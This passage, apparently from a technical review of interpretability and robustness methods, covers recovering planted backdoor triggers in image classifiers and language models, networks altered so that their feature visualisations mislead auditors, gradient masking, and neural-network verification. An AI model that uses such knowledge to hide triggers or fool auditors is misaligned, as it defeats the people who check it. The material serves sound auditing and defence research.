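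A trigger's strength was a poor guide to how easily people could identify it. Elephant skin worked on every test image, but only 4% of the people who saw all the methods' images picked it. The natural features were the weakest triggers, yet people usually recognised them when the images came from a generator or a library of real pictures, because those methods are good at showing whole objects. A style is spread across the image, so a pasted patch can at best contain a sample of it.

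Results also varied unpredictably between similar methods. For the fork trigger, 98% of participants chose correctly with the perturbed generator and 1% with the retrained one. Participants averaged 49% when they saw every method's images together. They would have averaged about 72% if they had seen only the best method's images for each trigger, but in practice nobody would know which images to trust.

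Casper and colleagues also tried using CLIP in place of the human participants. CLIP did worse than people, with an average confidence in the right option of 6% to 21%, depending on the method.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four triggers that the researchers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify them. Entrants knew which class each trigger forced but had no list of options to choose from. A second challenge was to beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers, and Yun's team did so with a modified version of the retrained generator.

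| Entry | Spoon (forces "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and others | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

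These results are impressive because the secret triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images. In some of the wrong guesses, the search had probably found something that ordinary training associates with the target class, which is a typical problem. For example, boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum.

Tagade and Rumbelow ran into this problem with activation maximisation. When they maximised the logit, the strongest ordinary features of the class tended to crowd out the trigger. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but still saw this tendency in their images. Moore's team penalised patches for resembling the target class, then used CLIP to describe the result in words and a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.

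Nicolson's method, which got all four right, doesn't construct an input at all. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v$ in the network's activation space, with the help of CLIP, and calculates how fast the logit of a class changes along it:

$$S = v \cdot \nabla_h \, z_{\text{class}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity and $z_{\text{class}}$ is the logit. To pick out the trigger, one can compare these sensitivities with those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and look for concepts that affect only the tampered network. Yun's team, the other team with a perfect score, also compared the tampered network's answers with those of an untampered network.

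No entry solved the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now use these tools to find patch and natural-feature triggers, but that with styles, either the tools fail on them or they are too hard for crowdworkers to recognise.

### Triggers in language models

Success on images hasn't carried over easily to text, where Graham and colleagues mostly failed to recover planted triggers.

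A text trigger can be much harder to find gradually than an image patch. Half a smiley patch may raise the forced class's score a little, so a search can improve the patch step by step. But suppose a language model produces the forced output only when a prompt contains three particular tokens in order, and otherwise behaves normally. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ such sequences, far more than a search can test, and changing one token at a time gives no sign of progress until the other two are right. Real triggers may be easier to find, since a model can also learn to respond to part of a phrase or to something with a similar meaning.

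### From planted faults to natural ones

In the benchmark paper, Casper and colleagues caution that real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and response. The natural-feature triggers partly address this concern because they are weak, they involve ordinary objects, and the network learned them from unedited photographs, much as it might learn to associate forks with food.

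A bigger difference is that the searchers knew the network had faults and which classes the triggers forced. Someone checking an ordinary ImageNet classifier for mistakes between two classes would have 999,000 ordered pairs to check, and SNAFUE's large run covered about half a percent of them. The two perfect entries in the competition could also compare the network with an untampered one. Someone looking for a natural fault has no such reference, because another classifier trained on the same photographs may well have learned the same false association.

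SNAFUE's record suggests that a method can be good at exposing natural faults without being good at identifying secret triggers. It found working pictures for all nine natural faults that researchers already knew about, but Nguyen used it in the competition and identified only one of the four secret triggers. Four triggers are too few to rank methods with confidence, and a person had to guess the triggers from SNAFUE's pictures. Still, a researcher who chose tools by the competition alone would have passed over one that had exposed many natural faults.

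The copy/paste results are therefore better evidence about natural faults than the planted triggers are. They show that these searches can uncover false associations that nobody planted, mostly between classes that already look alike. Success on planted triggers adds some confidence that a method will find similar natural faults, in which a recognisable object pushes the answer towards a class the researcher has thought to check. It is much weaker evidence that the method will find faults involving a style or a texture. Nearly everyone missed the elephant-skin trigger even though it controlled the network's answer every time, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out even a strong fault.

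## When do input-space probes mislead?

An image found by optimisation may strongly activate a unit and still reveal little about how the network processes photographs.

### Do visualisations activate the same units as photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a sanity check for feature visualisations. They reasoned that a good visualisation of the "cat" logit should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. If it produces a high logit through quite different units, it doesn't explain how the network recognises a real cat.

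They tested Olah and colleagues' Fourier method on GoogLeNet's output units, because each unit has a known function. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. At every layer, they calculated the average rank correlation between the activations for three kinds of image pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualisation and a photograph of the same class. A rank correlation is 1 when the layer's activations fall in the same order for both images, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They compared only a sample of the photographs, because comparing them all would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

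They then rescaled the results so that 0 means "as similar as photographs of different classes" and 1 means "as similar as photographs of the same class". If the correlation at some layer is 0.5 for photographs of the same class, 0.3 for photographs of different classes, and 0.32 for visualisations and photographs, the rescaled score is (0.32 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to zero. In these layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a visualisation of "cat" as it was to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the search had maximised the final logit directly. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not be a problem, since a useful visualisation can differ from a photograph in its edges and colours. But the scores stayed low into the middle of the network,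 where a visualisation of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail the check, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, a set of photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although a visualisation may differ far more from the training images than anything in NINCO does.

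Evidence from one method and ten output units of one network is too narrow to support Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their correlation also gives equal weight to every activation in a layer, including those that hardly affect the logit. Suppose a cat logit depends on only 10 of a layer's 500 channels. A visualisation might activate those 10 exactly as a photograph of a cat does, but leave out the sofas and lawns that activate the other 490 in photographs. It would score badly even though it isolated what the logit depends on.

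Passing the check doesn't guarantee a faithful picture either. Geirhos and colleagues themselves give the example of a unit that responds only to grass. If its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture will probably pass, but a viewer may conclude that the unit detects cows.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) suggests a way to improve the check. It compares activations layer by layer to evaluate attribution methods. It also intervenes on particular activations to test whether the network's answer depends on them, because similarity alone can't establish that. A similar intervention for visualisations could distinguish the ten channels that matter from the other 490.

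VITAL, the method that matches the activations of real photographs, may also produce pictures that the network processes more naturally. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people how closely each visualisation of an inner unit resembled the image patches that activate the unit most. Participants rated VITAL's pictures much higher than MACO's. However, VITAL uses such patches as references, so some of the resemblance is built in. A high score on a layer-by-layer check would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

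### What the strongest input leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies even when the search works perfectly. Suppose every pixel and every activation lies between 0 and 1. The search returns the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. Someone then uses this information to predict the unit's activation $f(x)$ on other inputs.

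Anyone who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations will be wrong by at most half the range. For most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever the rule and whatever the function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind that has the same visualisation and satisfies

$$\sup_x |f'(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \geq \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the prediction and the left-hand side is the largest error over all possible inputs.

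Two pixels are enough to see why. Consider these two units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.1 - 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.9 - 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

Both units have their highest activation, 1, at $(0, 1)$ and their lowest, 0, at $(1, 0)$, so their visualisations are identical. But at $(1, 1)$ the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The first unit depends mostly on $x_2$ and the second mostly on $x_1$, but the visualisations don't show this because optimisation pushes each pixel to one end of its range. Searching over inputs of a fixed L2 length would have produced different visualisations, since the best input is then proportional to the weights.

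The table gives the results for each kind of function. "No" means nobody can guarantee a correct prediction from the visualisation, not that every prediction will be wrong.

| What is known about the unit's function | Can we predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can we predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
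| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear within separate regions, as in a ReLU network | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
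| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half.

These results depend on a strict definition of success. The theorem measures a prediction rule's error on the worst input anywhere in the space, so a rule that is right about every photograph still fails if it is wrong about a single pattern of noise. A network also counts as "trained" if its function is the best fit to some set of data, even one made up of the function's own outputs. Practically any network meets this condition, which doesn't reflect the fact that real image classifiers learn from photographs.

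A visualisation may therefore be right about a particular network. In the experiments described earlier, people who saw optimised images predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for every function a person reads correctly, there is another on which the same reading fails, and that nobody can currently tell in advance which kind of function they have. Their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often ordinary training produces such functions.

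They still describe feature visualisation as a useful tool. They recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. They point out that the theorem also applies to dataset examples, because two functions can have the same ten strongest inputs and still behave differently elsewhere.

They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people made better predictions when the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the search (correlation −0.36). A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was not correlated with prediction accuracy. The evidence is preliminary, but it is consistent with the theorem, which suggests that stronger assumptions about a unit make its visualisation more informative.

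Optimised inputs can also produce activations far outside the range that photographs produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. One image activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. Knowing which image activates the area most also doesn't tell us how the area distinguishes one ordinary photograph from another.

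Somebody can also make a network's visualisations misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that its visualisations showed unrelated images, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on visualisations of a network that somebody else trained.

### One picture for many inputs

Even an accurate picture is usually one of many that the search could have returned. Suppose a unit adds the amount of fur in an image, $x_1$, to the amount of feathers, $x_2$, and its activation can't exceed 1:

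$$h(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\; 1)$$

Gradient ascent raises both amounts equally until the activation reaches 1. A search from $(0.8, 0)$ ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$, and one from $(0, 0.8)$ ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$. Someone who sees only the first result would probably call the unit a fur detector, but the picture is mostly fur only because the search started with fur. A penalty on the length of the input would favour $(0.5, 0.5)$, but that picture is no more correct than the others, because the unit responds equally to all three.

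Running the search from several different starting points can expose this kind of error. But if every search begins with faint noise and uses the same penalty, the results may agree because of that shared setup, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the unit responds most strongly to that particular picture.

A unit with several triggers causes a different problem. Suppose $x_1$ now measures how much an image looks like a cat, $x_2$ how much it looks like a car, and the unit's activation is

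$$h(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1,\; 0.8x_2)$$

A perfect cat gives an activation of 1 and a perfect car gives 0.8. The highest activation requires a cat, so a perfect search would never need to show a car, and more computation wouldn't change that. A search that starts at $(0.1, 0.5)$ has a gradient only along $x_2$, so it produces a car and stops at an activation of 0.8. This is a local optimum, so the search fails if judged by activation alone, but it reveals the second trigger.

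Keeping only the strongest of several results is therefore a mistake. Olah and colleagues' diversity term can reveal several of a neuron's triggers, but one may still be missing from all the pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, warn that visualisations can encourage people to assume, wrongly, that the picture represents all of the neuron's behaviour.

Other local optima reveal nothing useful, as happened in the weakest of the repeated text searches described earlier.

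### Gradients that hide a nearby boundary

A search that follows gradients can also fail when the gradients are uninformative. In the two-input example $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$, suppose a program rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before the network scores it. Tiny changes around $(1, 1)$ no longer affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The decision boundary is still nearby, since the input $(0.6, 1.3)$, at a distance of 0.5, scores −0.1 and gets the other answer.

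Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined gradient masking caused by the design of defences against adversarial examples. Some defences include steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others process the input randomly, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

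Each problem has a remedy. A researcher can apply the rounding when calculating the score but ignore it when calculating the gradient. In the two-input example, this restores the gradient $(2, -1)$, and the search soon crosses the boundary. For random processing, the researcher can average the gradient over many runs. For long chains, the researcher may be able to rewrite the input in terms of other variables and search over those instead.

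Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the network, but seven relied on masked gradients. Under the new searches, accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of those seven and to 55% for the other. The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure its developers had reported.

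Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single gradient step changes more labels than a search with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients work better than attacks that do.
- The search sometimes fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

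These signs can reveal a problem, but their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test and warned that it doesn't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might not be complete.

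Gradient masking can also occur without a defence. If a ReLU unit is off at the starting image, the gradient of its output is zero, so activation maximisation can't begin, and someone might conclude that nothing activates the unit. Maximising the unit's summed input instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Proof in place of search

To show that no adversarial example exists within a budget, a researcher has to account for every permitted input. Formal verification does this by calculating with whole ranges of values at once.

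Suppose the score is $2\max(x_1, 0) - x_2$, the input is $(0.2, -0.5)$, and the L-infinity budget is 0.4. Within the budget, $x_1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so the first term lies between 0 and 1.2. Since $x_2$ lies between −0.9 and −0.1, the score lies between 0.1 and 2.1. The score is always positive, so no permitted change can alter the answer, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a gradient or the choice of starting point.

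In larger networks, such ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units both output the same input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The true score is always 0.1. But a program that tracks only the range of each unit must allow for the first being 0 while the second is 1, so it gives a lower limit of −0.9. Splitting the range of $x$ into 11 equal parts raises the lower limit above 0, because within each part the two units can appear to differ by at most 0.091. If ten inputs each had to be split this way, there would be $11^{10}$ combinations, or about 26 billion.

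The best tools use less computation. They bound each unit with linear functions of the input, which would cancel correctly in this example, and split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose, often by whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off. But the number of combinations can double with each unit whose state is uncertain, so a tool may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

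Researchers have compared such tools since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. The table below shows the results of α,β-CROWN, which won the previous round, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In that round, each tool ran on a single rented machine, with at most six hours for a whole set of problems.

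| Networks | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Convolutional network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
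| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allowed a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and are about 60% accurate. Their problems allowed each input value to change by only one brightness level, yet the tool couldn't settle 75 of the 200 in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

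The transformer problems exclude every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts. For the 75 undecided problems, this very thorough search found no adversarial example and the best tool could not prove that none exists, so these problems may or may not have adversarial examples.

SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations by sampling inputs and refining the most promising ones. If it finds no violation, it can report that none exists. It declared 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems safe, but α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and proved only 433 safe, so SobolBox must have missed counterexamples in at least 362. The sentence classifiers have only 30 inputs, far fewer than the thousands in an image.

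The same problems show the limits of verification for text. Each input is 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, and the tools check every point in a box around the summaries of several paraphrases. A proof covers all the paraphrases in the box, but a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. These classifiers are also tiny compared with Gemma 2 2B, which has roughly two billion weights.

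A claimed proof can be wrong, because verification tools are programs and can have bugs. On 50 problems designed to test the tools, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample every time, but two other entrants, NeuralSAT and CORA, wrongly declared 12 and 18 of the problems safe, respectively. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples changed the network's answer on one machine but not on another. The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs for their claims of safety.

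NNV, one of the entrants, includes a statistical method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV classified 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as safe, probably by this method. Since α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, the two tools must have given conflicting results on at least 19.

Randomised smoothing also gives a probabilistic guarantee and works for a network of any size, because it only needs to run the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the leading answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The majority answer can't change within an L2 distance of

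$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share $p$ of the values fall. The worst case is a flat boundary. If it lies at distance $R$ from the image, exactly a share $p$ of the noisy copies fall on the original side, and moving the image to the boundary turns the vote into a tie.

Researchers estimate $p$ from a sample because they can't run every noisy copy. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 copies, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least 0.993 and $R$ is at least 1.23. Running 100,000 copies, all with the same answer, raises the lower bound on $R$ only to 1.91. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.23 allows every value to change by about 0.8 brightness levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

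Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is also very strong on that scale, so the network usually needs special training to recognise anything through it. Even then, the guaranteed margin applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on the original image. Smoothing therefore can't rule out that the network a researcher set out to study has an adversarial example very close to the image.
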